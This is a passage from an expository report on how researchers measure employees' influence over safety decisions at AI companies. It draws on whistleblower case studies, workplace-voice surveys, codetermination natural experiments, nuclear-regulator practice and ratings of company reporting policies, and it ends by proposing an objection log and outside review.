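The chance that six famous cases would all be successes is about 13%. For six reports chosen at random from all reports, it would be 0.2^6, or about one in 16,000. These rates are invented, but they show how a collection of famous cases could make reporting look likely to succeed even if it usually fails.

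Fame may also help cause the change, because a company may find a Senate hearing harder to ignore than a memo. In that case the high success rate of famous whistleblowers is partly real. An employee still couldn't use it to predict her own chances, since she can't know beforehand whether her case will attract attention.

"Company-level change" is also a loose standard. Gebru wanted to publish her research, and the reorganisation after her departure did not let her do that. Other Google employees had also protested against the search engine, so its end can't be attributed to Poulson alone. Jones's case comes closest to showing influence on a safety decision about an AI system, but the influence was small.

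### Beri and Baker's 30 cases

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker usually spent between an hour and a half and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic sources.

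Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 definitely suffered retaliation and the evidence on three others was unclear, which puts the retaliation rate at 57–67%. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unfairly, and whistleblowing hurt the careers of 43–57%. Even a random sample of 30 whistleblowers would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

Beri and Baker warn that their sample contains only people who "tipped successfully", and that it favours famous cases. They would have liked to include reports that had no effect and wrongdoing that nobody reported, but such cases often never become public. These gaps could bias the retaliation rate in either direction. The rate may be too high because an unfair dismissal makes a case more likely to become famous, or too low because the sample omits people whose employers' retaliation frightened them into dropping a complaint.

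The study therefore can't show what would happen to a researcher who reported a concern at OpenAI today, but it suggests that fear of retaliation is reasonable even among people whose reports succeed. At least 43% of the whistleblowers had to overcome that fear, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

### From internal to outside reports

Half of the 30 people first told someone inside their organisation and half told an outsider, but at least 25 (83%) made their last report to an outsider. At least ten of the 15 who started inside therefore went outside later, which is the most useful result for measuring influence. Beri and Baker note that an earlier study, without their bias towards famous cases, had found the same shift.

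When an employee reports a concern internally before going outside, outsiders learn that she gave the company a chance to respond and wasn't satisfied with the result. If her first report is dated, a researcher can also compare leadership's plans before and after it. A count of leaks doesn't show any of this. Suppose 200 employees at one company raise concerns internally in a year and 10 of them later go to the press, while at another company eight raise concerns and four of them go to the press. The first company has more leaks, but only 5% of those who raised concerns there gave up on the internal process, compared with 50% at the second.

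Outsiders rarely know how many people raised concerns internally, though some researchers have obtained such figures from internal reporting systems in other industries. Without that number, Beri and Baker's sample of ten or more people can't show how often raising concerns internally fails. Someone whose manager fixed the problem had no reason to go further and would probably never have become famous.

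An employee who takes a safety concern outside the company may have had a fair hearing and lost a reasonable argument, so her disclosure doesn't prove that leadership was wrong. It is stronger evidence that staff lack influence when the company never answered her, or agreed with her and then did nothing.

### What anonymous leaks can show

In AIWI's collection, 16 of the 22 cases (73%) are anonymous, compared with four of the 30 (13%) in Beri and Baker's. The two collections differ too much in how cases were found to show a trend, although AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is "far outpacing" public disclosure. Lists of notable whistleblowers favour named people, as Beri and Baker point out, whereas AIWI looked for anonymous reports in a single year of unusually intense press coverage. Some of AIWI's anonymous sources may also identify themselves later.

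A leaker may stay anonymous because she fears retaliation, because she has tried the internal channels and no longer trusts them, or just because she is answering a call from a reporter, since reporters routinely offer anonymity. Distrust is the strongest evidence about influence because it comes from experience of how leadership responds. Fear is better evidence of what leadership does to critics than of whether it listens to them. A leak made only because it was convenient provides almost no evidence of either, and might come from an executive trying to win an internal argument through the press.

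AIWI says that in each of its 16 cases, internal channels for the concern were missing, inadequate or part of the problem, which suggests that employees distrusted them. But AIWI relied on public sources and didn't contact the companies to corroborate the information, so it mostly has the leakers' side. It would help if reporters said whether a leaker had raised the matter internally, when, and what answer she got, which they could do without naming her.

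Companies can also reduce leaks without making staff any happier. AIWI reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that searched internal messages, email and documents to find out which employees had seen leaked information. Such a tool works best on secrets that few people know, so it could trace the details of a five-person meeting about delaying a release more easily than a complaint shared by hundreds of employees. Employees therefore take the greatest risk when they leak the information that could best show why leadership made a decision.

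### How the law affects what becomes public

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report violations of law to the government or inside the company. LawAI points out that it does not cover reports of dangers that involve no violation of law. For example, it does not protect an employee who warns the government about the legal release of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

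SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, closes part of this gap. It protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, even if no other law forbids what the company is doing. In the version LawAI analysed before the bill passed, a danger counted as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause a billion dollars in damage, and do so in one of four listed ways. LawAI said this would exclude, for example, a model that gives excellent advice on using conventional explosives in terrorist attacks. The enacted law covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks, so an engineer in another department who discovers a problem may not qualify.

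AIWI's 2026 collection still describes the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act as a proposal. The bill would protect AI workers across the United States, including those who report serious dangers that break no law, and would stop companies from using contracts to remove that protection. Until Congress passes something like it, non-disclosure agreements can deter employees from speaking up even where a court might refuse to enforce them. In 2024 the OpenAI employees behind the "Right to Warn" letter had to rely on investor-protection law, and their lawyers argued to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements broke the commission's rules.

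None of these protections clearly covers an employee who goes to a journalist. Federal trade-secret law also protects some disclosures, but only confidential ones made to the government or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law. An employee with evidence of a legal but dangerous release can therefore have good legal reasons to stay anonymous even if she trusts her managers. Conversations with outside evaluators such as METR are also risky unless the company has authorised them. Korbak and Balesni say they had authorisation, so OpenAI's rules at the time matter a great deal to their case.

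Better legal protection could also make public leaks a worse measure of discontent. If employees trusted the confidential route to the authorities, they would have less reason to go to reporters, so leaks might fall even as serious complaints rose.

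## How researchers measure employee influence in other organisations

Researchers who study factories, hospitals and power stations often have more evidence than the leaks and protests that outsiders rely on at AI companies, because employers give them records or let them question staff. Governments also sometimes change employees' legal rights at some firms but not others, which lets researchers compare the two groups.

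### Asking who has influence

Arnold Tannenbaum, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, plotted employees' answers on a *control graph*. The horizontal axis shows the levels of an organisation, such as workers, supervisors and managers, and the height of the line shows the average rating of each level's influence. A line that rises steeply towards management means that people think managers have most of the influence, while one that is high throughout means they think every level has a lot.

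*Control in Organizations* (Tannenbaum, 1962) describes a study of 31 departments that did much the same work for one company. Ordinary employees rated how much "say or influence" their manager, their supervisors and the workers themselves had on what went on in the department. The five-point scale ran from little or no influence to a very great deal. Employees in the most productive third of departments rated all three groups as more influential than employees in the least productive third did.

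Tannenbaum concluded that influence is not a fixed quantity that managers lose whenever workers gain some. A supervisor who asks for suggestions and acts on them may find that his staff are also readier to do what he asks. His example of two power plants, taken from a study by Mann and Hoffman, shows how this looks in numbers. The workers gave these average ratings out of 5:

| Level | Older plant | New automated plant | Difference |
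|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2.64 | 3.12 | +0.48 |
| Foremen | 2.42 | 3.51 | +1.09 |
| Front office | 4.56 | 4.48 | −0.08 |

The average across the three levels is about 3.2 in the older plant and 3.7 in the new one. Workers and foremen had more say in the new plant, while the front office had almost as much as in the older one. But the question about workers asked how much say their foreman gave them, whereas the other two asked how much say foremen and the front office had in the plant. Comparing the two plants at each level is therefore safer than concluding that foremen in the new plant had more influence than workers.

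An experiment with about 200 clerks at one company is better evidence that such ratings respond to real changes. The company let the clerks make decisions their superiors had previously made about work assignments, holiday schedules, breaks and overtime. The clerks then reported having more control themselves, without reporting a corresponding fall in their managers' control.

Asking employees how much control they have is a better way to measure it than looking at productivity. Productivity rose in this group, but it also rose in a second group whose clerks had lost some control. A study of 30 car dealerships found no relationship between the dealerships' success and the total amount of control that salesmen reported.

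The control graph's main weakness is that it measures perceived influence. Employees in a well-run department may rate everyone's influence generously because they like working there. They may also overestimate their own influence if a manager consults them warmly and then does what he had already planned. They will underestimate it if he expects them to object to a plan and drops it without ever telling them about it.

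The answers also depend on who is asked. Workers in 98% of the organisations Tannenbaum discusses felt they had less control than they should, but none of the supervisory groups thought workers should have more.

Another difficulty is that the usual general question, about control over "what goes on" in a department, covers a lot. *Task-Relevant Control in Organizations* (1979) reports a study of 526 people at four levels of an insurance company's 20 regional offices. They were asked this question and also about control over specific responsibilities. The expected relationships between control and an independent measure of the offices' effectiveness held only partly.

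### Asking about one decision at a time

The Industrial Democracy in Europe project asked about employees' influence over a list of separate decisions, ranging from daily working arrangements to major investments, because a single overall rating can obscure whether employees have a say over the holiday rota or over an investment. The project covered ten European countries in the 1970s. *Industrial Democracy in Europe Revisited*, by the IDE International Research Group, extends the research to the following decade.

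For each decision, people rated how much influence different groups had. The project also used a ladder of involvement, which could be adapted to a product release like this:

1. I am not involved.
2. Someone tells me about the release beforehand.
3. I can give my opinion.
4. Management takes my opinion into account.
5. I have an equal part in the decision.
6. I decide on my own.

Suppose an engineer rates her involvement as 5 for her working hours, 4 for the tools she uses and 1 for releases. Her average of 3.3 looks moderate, even though she has no involvement in releases.

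The project's researchers also recorded the rights that laws and agreements gave employees in the same decisions, so they could check whether people with a formal right to be consulted reported more influence in practice. They generally found that workers had little influence over long-term decisions such as investments, and management had much more.

The ladder is more precise than a general question, but it still depends on people knowing how a decision was made. A machine operator can say whether anyone asked for her opinion about a new factory, but probably not whether the directors took it into account, because they may have discussed it without her. She can therefore answer the second and third steps reliably with facts, but has to make a judgement about influence to answer the fourth.

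Similar scales exist for particular professions. Villanova University's *Decisional Involvement Scale* describes a 21-item questionnaire for nurses about decisions on nursing policy and the conditions in which they practise. Nurses report both how involved they are in these decisions and how involved they would like to be.

### The voice gap

A *voice gap* is the difference between how much say workers report having on an issue and how much they think they ought to have. In *Worker Voice in America*, Kochan, Yang and colleagues (2019) used it to study whether American unions had declined because workers had lost interest in having a say or because they wanted one and couldn't get it. Union membership alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers asked workers how much say they had and wanted on various issues. Many wanted more than they had.

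To apply the method to a release decision, a researcher might ask how much say an employee has over when a product is ready, from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal). A second question would ask how much she should have. Here are invented answers from four employees:

| Employee | Say she has | Say she wants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 3 |

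The average gap is (2 + 1 + 0 + 3) / 4 = 1.5 points, and three of the four employees want more say than they have. Both figures are worth reporting because one very frustrated person can raise the average a lot. Someone who wants less responsibility than she has would have a negative gap, which could cancel out a colleague's positive gap in the average.

The most recent large survey of this kind covered about 18,000 American workers in 2025 and 2026, according to Upjohn Institute's *New American Job Quality Study findings to be presented at LERA*. *The Worker Voice Gap* (Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan, 2026) uses this survey to report that nearly three-quarters of workers want more say than they have on pay, working conditions and new technology. The gap between the say they want and the say they have is largest for pay, but a majority also want more say over new technology. Workers with larger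 gaps are less satisfied with their jobs and more likely to feel physically unsafe, even after adjusting for industry, occupation and many other characteristics.

The gap between the say workers want and the say they have is not a measure of influence, because it also depends on how much they want. Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan found that workers represented by a union had larger gaps over working conditions and technology than other workers. They attribute part of this to unionized workers wanting more say, perhaps because belonging to a union has taught them to expect it. If a union raises its members' say from 2 to 3 and the say they want from 3 to 5, their gap doubles from 1 to 2, even though they have more influence than before. A gap can also shrink because people have given up hope of being heard.

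Díaz‐Linhart, Kochan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Voice Gap Influence Workers’ Job Attitudes and Well‐Being?*, surveyed 1,307 American workers and found that the workers distinguished between a say over their own interests and a say over wider matters. Marxist Sociology Blog's *What constitutes a quality job* (2025), which describes the same study, gives pay and working conditions as examples of the first, and the firm's performance and operations as examples of the second. Most decisions about whether a product is safe to release would fall into the second group. A company could therefore close the voice gap on pay and conditions and still give its staff no say over safety.

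Díaz‐Linhart and colleagues recruited their respondents through Prolific, an online survey platform, so the sample may not represent American workers in general. This is a bigger problem for estimating how common voice gaps are than for testing whether people distinguish between the two kinds.

### Comparing firms with and without legal rights

Asking employees whether a board seat gives them influence doesn't show what would have happened without it. Researchers can instead compare firms with and without employee directors, but these firms also differ in other ways. A Norwegian study by Christine Blandhol, Magne Mogstad and colleagues found that workers earned more at firms with employees on the board. Those firms also tended to be larger and more unionised, and once the researchers accounted for this, representation itself made little if any difference to pay.

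A *natural experiment* deals with this problem by using an event that changes one group's situation for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Jäger and Heining used the unexpected deaths of workers to study how difficult they are to replace. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and several co-authors have used changes in the law to study the effects of formal voice.

In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied a German reform of August 1994. Until then, German stock corporations generally had to give employees a third of the seats on their supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. The reform ended this requirement for smaller corporations founded after that date but kept it for many that already existed. Similar firms founded a few months apart could therefore be permanently subject to different rules.

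The comparison between them still needs a correction, because older firms may pay more simply for being older. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining checked their results against limited liability companies, whose rules did not depend on whether they were founded before or after the reform. Suppose pay averages €52,000 at the older stock corporations and €50,000 at the younger ones, while the older limited liability companies pay €1,500 more than the younger ones. These invented figures would put the effect of board representation at

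(52,000 − 50,000) − 1,500 = €500 a year.

This is a *difference-in-differences* estimate. It assumes that, without the seats, the pay difference between older and younger firms would have been the same for both types of firm.

The study found no effect of employee directors on wages or on how firms divided their income between workers and owners. If anything, firms with employee directors invested more than those without, contrary to the common fear that such directors deter investment.

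In *Voice at Work*, Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found similarly small effects in Finland. From 1991, employees of firms with at least 150 workers had a right to minority representation in the firm's governing bodies. The study compared changes in these firms after the law with changes in smaller ones. On Hirschman's account of exit and voice, people with a better way to complain should be less likely to leave, but the number of workers who quit did not change. Job security, health, pay and workers' own ratings of their jobs improved slightly at most. A workplace consultation law, which covered more firms from 2008, also had limited effects. Interviews and surveys suggested that representatives mainly helped workers and employers share information and added little to workers' power.

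### Why board seats change so little

The simplest explanation is that employee directors can be outvoted. On a board of 12 with four employee seats, the employee directors need votes from three of the other eight directors for a majority. They can ask questions and record an objection, but they can't stop a plan that all the shareholders' directors support. Even in Germany's largest companies, where employees have half the seats, the chair normally comes from the shareholders' side and has a second vote to break a tie.

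Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider evidence in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and found that codetermination laws had mostly zero or small positive effects. They argue that the laws give workers little authority. Another explanation they offer is that workers in countries with such laws tend to have plenty of informal voice already, so a new legal right may add little. They think unions and collective bargaining may matter too.

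These explanations have different implications for companies where staff have little formal voice. If the laws are weak, a few board seats would probably achieve as little there as in Finland. If Finnish workers needed the law less, the same seats might achieve more at an American company whose staff have no union. The studies can't show which explanation is right because they did not test the laws in places where workers had little voice to begin with.

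The Finnish evidence on sharing information suggests that a minority seat may also be more useful when directors don't know about a problem than when they know and want to proceed anyway. An employee on the board can tell directors that a product failed a test, and they may change their minds. But if they already know about the failure and still want to release the product, employees would need the power to block the release.

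Some employee bodies can block certain management decisions. German employers need their works council's agreement on certain measures, including the scheduling of working hours and new technology that can monitor employees. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration panel decides. A fair comparison group is harder to find for works councils because employees choose whether to set one up, and those who do may already have had more conflict with management or a better relationship with it.

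The main weakness of these natural experiments is that they measure outcomes found in official data, such as pay and job changes. An employee director who persuaded the board to delay a dangerous product would have influenced a safety decision without changing anyone's wages. The studies are therefore good evidence against large effects on pay, but only indirect evidence about safety. Rose and Hagen (2019), in *The perceived influence of employee board members on decisions*, instead studied how much influence employee directors in Denmark and Norway are thought to have. Such research can get closer to the decisions themselves, but it again has the problems of relying on perceptions.

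### Why more reports can mean more trust

Companies' internal records can show what employees said before an argument became public. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports that employees of American public companies had made through hotlines and similar systems. The records came from NAVEX Global, which runs such systems for many employers. Companies whose employees used the systems more tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements.

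The number of reports depends on both the number of problems and people's willingness to report them. If employees at one company notice 100 problems in a year and report 10% of them, while employees at another notice 50 and report 50%, the first company will have 10 reports and the second will have 25.

| | Problems noticed | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 100 | 10% | 10 |
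| Second company | 50 | 50% | 25 |

The second company has two and a half times as many reports and half as many problems, and it has a chance to fix 25 of those problems before anyone sues. Managers who treat a low number of reports as success might be tempted to discourage reporting, which would reduce the number of reports but make the company less safe.

A rise in hotline reports could mean more problems or more trust among employees, so Stubben and Welch needed an outcome, such as lawsuits, that doesn't directly depend on employees' willingness to use the hotline. Their study doesn't prove that reporting prevents lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. Many hotline reports also concern harassment or colleagues' conduct, so they may be weak evidence of how a company treats technical objections to a product.

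A report also shows only that someone spoke, so to get closer to measuring influence, a researcher needs to know what the company did next. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) describes a study by Romney and colleagues that followed 555 occasions over four years when employees raised an issue. On average, the organisation implemented 71.1% of what employees raised, and 83.1% of what was treated as urgent. Reports of problems tended to get a more urgent response than ideas for improvement, and so were more likely to be implemented.

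This is a much higher success rate than researchers who have left AI companies describe, but employees tend to raise issues they think management will accept. The average implies that about 395 of the 555 issues led to changes. If employees had kept quiet about another 555 issues because they seemed hopeless, the organisation would have acted on only about 36% of all the issues employees had. Some of the 395 changes might also have happened even if nobody had raised the issue. Measuring the influence of open letters by preference attainment has the same problem.

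Employees often stay silent even where their employer regularly invites comments. Tamme and Levin describe a consulting firm that surveys its project teams every week and got a 60% response rate in 2025. In a month's sample, only about 19% of the surveys contained a written comment. They propose an experiment that would randomly assign about 2,000 of the firm's consultants to have no structured way of speaking up, a human coach, or an AI agent that talks to them weekly. It would compare how many suggestions people made and how many the firm adopted. Random assignment would keep better-run teams from choosing better channels and skewing the comparison. The proposal has no results yet.

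### How the nuclear industry checks whether people feel free to speak

Nuclear regulators have particular reason to worry when workers stay silent, because a worker may be the only person who knows about a fault. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes safety concerns directly from plant workers and others. It calls these unverified claims *allegations* and publishes how many it receives about each site.

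Like leaks from AI companies, allegations made to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are ambiguous, because a nuclear plant worker may go to the regulator out of fear, distrust of her managers, or neither. A rise in allegations therefore helps the NRC decide where to look. To find out why allegations rose, inspectors interview workers, and plant operators or independent consultants survey them. They ask workers, for example, whether they would report a safety problem to their supervisor, whether they know other ways to raise it, and whether they have seen a colleague suffer for doing so.

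The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants plants to have a *safety-conscious work environment*, where employees feel free to raise concerns with managers or the regulator without fear of retaliation. It has sometimes treated employees' fear of speaking up as a safety problem in itself, and acted without waiting for an accident. In 1996, while the Millstone plant in Connecticut was shut down, it ordered the owner to bring in an independent overseer of how the company handled employees' safety concerns before restarting the reactors. In 2016 it warned the operator of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee that staff who ran the reactors no longer felt free to speak up.

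Surveys that ask employees whether they would speak up can underestimate fear for two reasons. Frightened people may not admit it, particularly in a small team where their answers could identify them. People who don't respond may also be more afraid than those who do. Suppose 60% of staff respond to a survey and 10% of them say they would be afraid to raise a concern. If 30% of those who didn't respond are afraid, the figure for all staff is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%, nearly twice what the survey found.

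Some people also answer with how they would like to behave rather than how they would. It may therefore be better to ask about specific obstacles, as *Power and Voice at Work* (NELP and Worker Institute at Cornell, 2021) does. In its survey, 47% of working New Yorkers said that possible retaliation could prevent them from refusing to work in unsafe conditions, compared with 37% in the rest of the country. Retaliation seemed less of a barrier to reporting sexual harassment, at 34% in New York and 25% elsewhere. These differences are a reason to ask separately about refusing work and reporting a problem, because someone might dare to do one but not the other.

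### What each method detects

| Method | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of influence | How much say people believe they have, or want | Decisions they know little about, and plans that leadership dropped in anticipation |
| Natural experiments | What a legal right changes on average | Informal influence that exists with or without the right, and effects that nobody recorded |
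| Internal records and surveys on speaking up | Willingness to speak, and sometimes how the company responded | Concerns nobody raised, and whether the company would have acted anyway |

These methods can give different but correct answers about the same company. Suppose a company gives its staff a third of the seats on its board. A natural experiment might find no effect on pay, while employees say they have more influence because they now hear about plans earlier. Internal safety reports might also double because people trust the new directors to read them. If the other directors still outvoted the staff directors on every disputed release, employees would be better informed and more willing to report safety concerns, but they would have no more influence over those votes.

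Natural experiments come closest to measuring influence as the difference employees' views make to a decision, because they compare firms that got the right being studied with firms that did not. But they estimate the effect of that right across many firms and can't show whether staff changed a particular release, which would take process tracing. Surveys and internal records can cover a single company and a single kind of decision, but they usually don't show what leadership would otherwise have done.

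## How employee influence could be measured directly at AI companies

No leading AI company is known to publish how often its staff change a safety decision. Outside groups have mostly rated the companies' written policies, and one has begun asking employees whether they feel able to speak. Neither approach measures influence. Doing so would require a record of what leadership planned, who objected and what happened next.

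### Ratings of written policies

AIWI rates how much AI companies disclose about their internal channels for reporting concerns. AIWI's *AI Companies* describes three levels. At Level 0, a company says only that it has a whistleblowing policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who can report what, to whom, and how long an investigation should take. At Level 2, it also publishes results, such as how many reports it resolved and what share of the people who made reports later left the company.

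All six rated companies reached Level 0, but only OpenAI reached Level 1 and none reached Level 2. The ratings are out of date for Anthropic, which has since published its policy. Level 2 is a realistic standard, as 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases. But AIWI rates only disclosure, so a company could reach Level 2 even if its published figures showed that it had ignored every report.

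The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the content of nine companies' policies with international standards on 29 points, such as whether employees can report anonymously. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, scored each point from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' answers to its survey. The table shows the five companies with the highest overall scores.

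| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

All nine companies got 0 for measuring whether their systems work, for example by tracking the outcomes of reports and cases of retaliation. The institute gave 0 wherever it found no information, so some companies may collect such figures privately. Meta's score of 2 in that row is for staff training.

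Measuring results also makes up only 4% of the overall score, because it is one of five points in its category and the overall score is the average of the five categories. A company that earned the other 28 points would score 9.6 out of 10 without ever checking what its reporting system achieved.

The scores are better at tracking what companies promise. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 company survey, OpenAI said its policy had no specific deadlines for acknowledging or resolving reports. OpenAI published a revised policy in January (OpenAI, 2026), and the 2026 Index gave the company full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months. But if OpenAI tests a model for only days, as the Financial Times reported in 2025, it could meet the three-month deadline and still answer an objection long after the model's release.

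The survey is also voluntary. Five of the nine companies completed it in 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI had completed it before but didn't in 2026, so the institute scored xAI's policy using its earlier answers.

A third set of scores comes from the safety frameworks in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, including "speak-up culture". On that criterion, Anthropic and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, OpenAI scored 25%, and most of the others scored 10% or less. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the evaluation, disclosed that it had contributed to G42's framework.

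Anthropic scored 90% for promising an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the executive in charge of the policy. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of the policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

These scores depend heavily on which document the evaluators read. xAI got 75% because its framework promised to protect whistleblowers, even though xAI had told the Future of Life Institute that its policy did not provide for anonymous reports and that management had to approve any investigation. OpenAI had published a separate whistleblowing policy but got 25%, because the evaluation covered only frameworks. Both scores follow from the method, but "speak-up culture" is a misleading name for what they measure, since a company can raise its score by adding a paragraph to its framework.

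### Why a good policy may change nothing

A company can fully follow an excellent policy for handling employees' concerns without giving those employees any influence over its decisions. Suppose an engineer reports that a model needs another month of testing. The company acknowledges her report within seven days, keeps her name confidential and asks an independent person to investigate. Within three months it explains why it disagrees. Nobody punishes her, but she has no influence on the release, and the model goes out on the planned date.

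Whistleblowing policies work best for wrongdoing, where an investigator can establish that someone broke a rule. Many safety disputes are about how much risk to accept, and protecting employees who object does not determine whether their objections prevail. Stelling and colleagues separately scored companies on whether anyone has a standing role in challenging management. Anthropic scored 90% for speak-up culture but only 25% on this measure. OpenAI tied for the highest score, 50%, because of its Safety Advisory Group, though its leadership can make decisions without the group's participation.

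Companies may also act differently than their policies suggest. The Future of Life Institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". Meta had obtained an emergency arbitration ruling against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir critical of the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

Google scored 9 out of 10 for stating that such agreements can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. A few months later, the lifelong ban on criticism in some of DeepMind's British contracts became public. The score may still have been right, because a contract can ban criticism in general but make an exception for safety reports. But an employee who remembers the ban and has never heard of the exception will probably still stay quiet.

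This kind of ignorance seems to be common. A large share of the current and former employees and contractors AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting systems. One insider expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another said that managers would automatically learn if someone took training on how to report concerns, which would discourage the people who needed it. *Call on AI Companies*, the post that launched AIWI's campaign, adds that reports may go to human resources staff who don't know how to handle them.

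### Measuring willingness to speak

Besides scoring policies, the Index has an indicator for whether employees feel safe raising concerns. Its standard of good practice includes at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". It also requires no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. The evidence the Index lists for the nine companies includes no such survey result and consists mostly of lawsuits, dismissals, leaks and contract disputes, along with a few public statements.

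A company with 1,000 employees could reach 70% and still have 300 people who were afraid to speak, possibly including the whole safety team. A low number of public leaks also counts as a good sign under the indicator, on the assumption that the company is dealing with problems internally, but fear would also keep leaks low. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation, which could mean that nothing happened or that nobody dared to talk about it.

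The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the July edition of its Index on 3 June 2026, so that edition could not reflect OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October. The institute's homepage still featured the July edition in early December.

The most direct attempt to ask employees is an anonymous survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Any employee of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI or xAI can take part. The core questions take about five minutes and an optional second part takes ten. They cover what concerns people know about, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they can use. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer.

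Anonymity makes it hard to confirm that respondents work at these companies. AIWI says it recruits through "verified entry points", which presumably means inviting people through routes that already suggest where they work. It includes simple questions that only insiders should be able to answer, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, and removes contradictory responses afterwards. These checks should catch careless impostors, but a former employee with a grudge could probably pass them.

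On the survey page, AIWI also promises "no metadata collection" in one place and says in another that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI may mean that it collects nothing that could identify a respondent, but an employee worried about exposure has good reason to want that stated explicitly.

A bigger limitation is that respondents select themselves. Suppose 10% of staff distrust their company's channels and are four times as likely as their colleagues to respond. They would then make up (0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 31% of the sample. The bias could also run the other way if the most frightened people avoid the survey. AIWI doesn't plan to compare or rank companies, which gives respondents less reason to flatter or punish their employer. But it also means outsiders won't learn whether staff at one company are more afraid than staff at another.

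AIWI plans to publish a report but appears not to have released any results by early December 2026. The results will probably provide much more information about fear and distrust than about influence.

### What direct measurement would need

The design below combines methods that researchers, regulators and auditors use in other organisations. It has not been tested at an AI company, and none is known to have adopted it.

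An outside body would first run a confidential survey of all staff, or of a random sample, every six months. It would ask the same questions each time and publish the response rate. Some questions would resemble those that nuclear inspectors ask workers about fear of retaliation, and others would use existing scales that measure influence over particular decisions. The most useful question would be whether respondents had a serious objection to a safety decision in the past six months and, if so, whether they raised it.

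The company would also keep a log of objections to major safety decisions, such as releases and large training runs. Each entry would record:

- the date, and what leadership planned to do at that time
- what the employee objected to and what she wanted instead
- how serious the danger was and how much the change would cost, both estimated before leadership decided
- leadership's answer, with its date and reasons
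- what the company did in the end, and what other pressures it was under.

The first entry is essential because it gives outsiders a baseline they almost never have. Estimating the cost in advance would also make it possible to test the claim that staff lose when safety is expensive.

The time a company takes to answer objections would be a separate measure, and it has to account for unanswered objections too. Suppose a company answers three objections after 2, 4 and 9 days and leaves two others unanswered after 60 days. The average for the answered objections is 5 days, but the median for all five is 9 days, and 40% have no answer. It would also help to report how many answers came before the decision took effect, since even a prompt reply is of little use if it comes after a release.

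Finally, outside evaluators would need access to the log, the survey data, and enough internal messages to check a sample of entries. The outside assessors OpenAI promised to embed might have had this access, but those it admitted in November could not read its internal chat. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) recommends that ambitious reviews include staff interviews as well as documents. It cites research suggesting that employees may tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't shared with senior management.

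The scope of the evaluators' work matters as much as their access. The Anthropic framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed called for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. Such reviewers could confirm that a log of objections existed without checking whether leadership had taken any of them seriously.

Companies have legitimate security concerns. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to access sensitive banking data held by Capital One. They suggest vetting reviewers, tracking which files they open and having them read sensitive documents in a secure room. These precautions are routine in banking, so security concerns justify controlling reviewers' access but not refusing it.

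Getting companies to agree may be harder. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for more openness about reporting systems. A company that opposes a campaign about its policy is unlikely to share its objection log voluntarily, so a regulator or an investor might have to require it.

### A worked example

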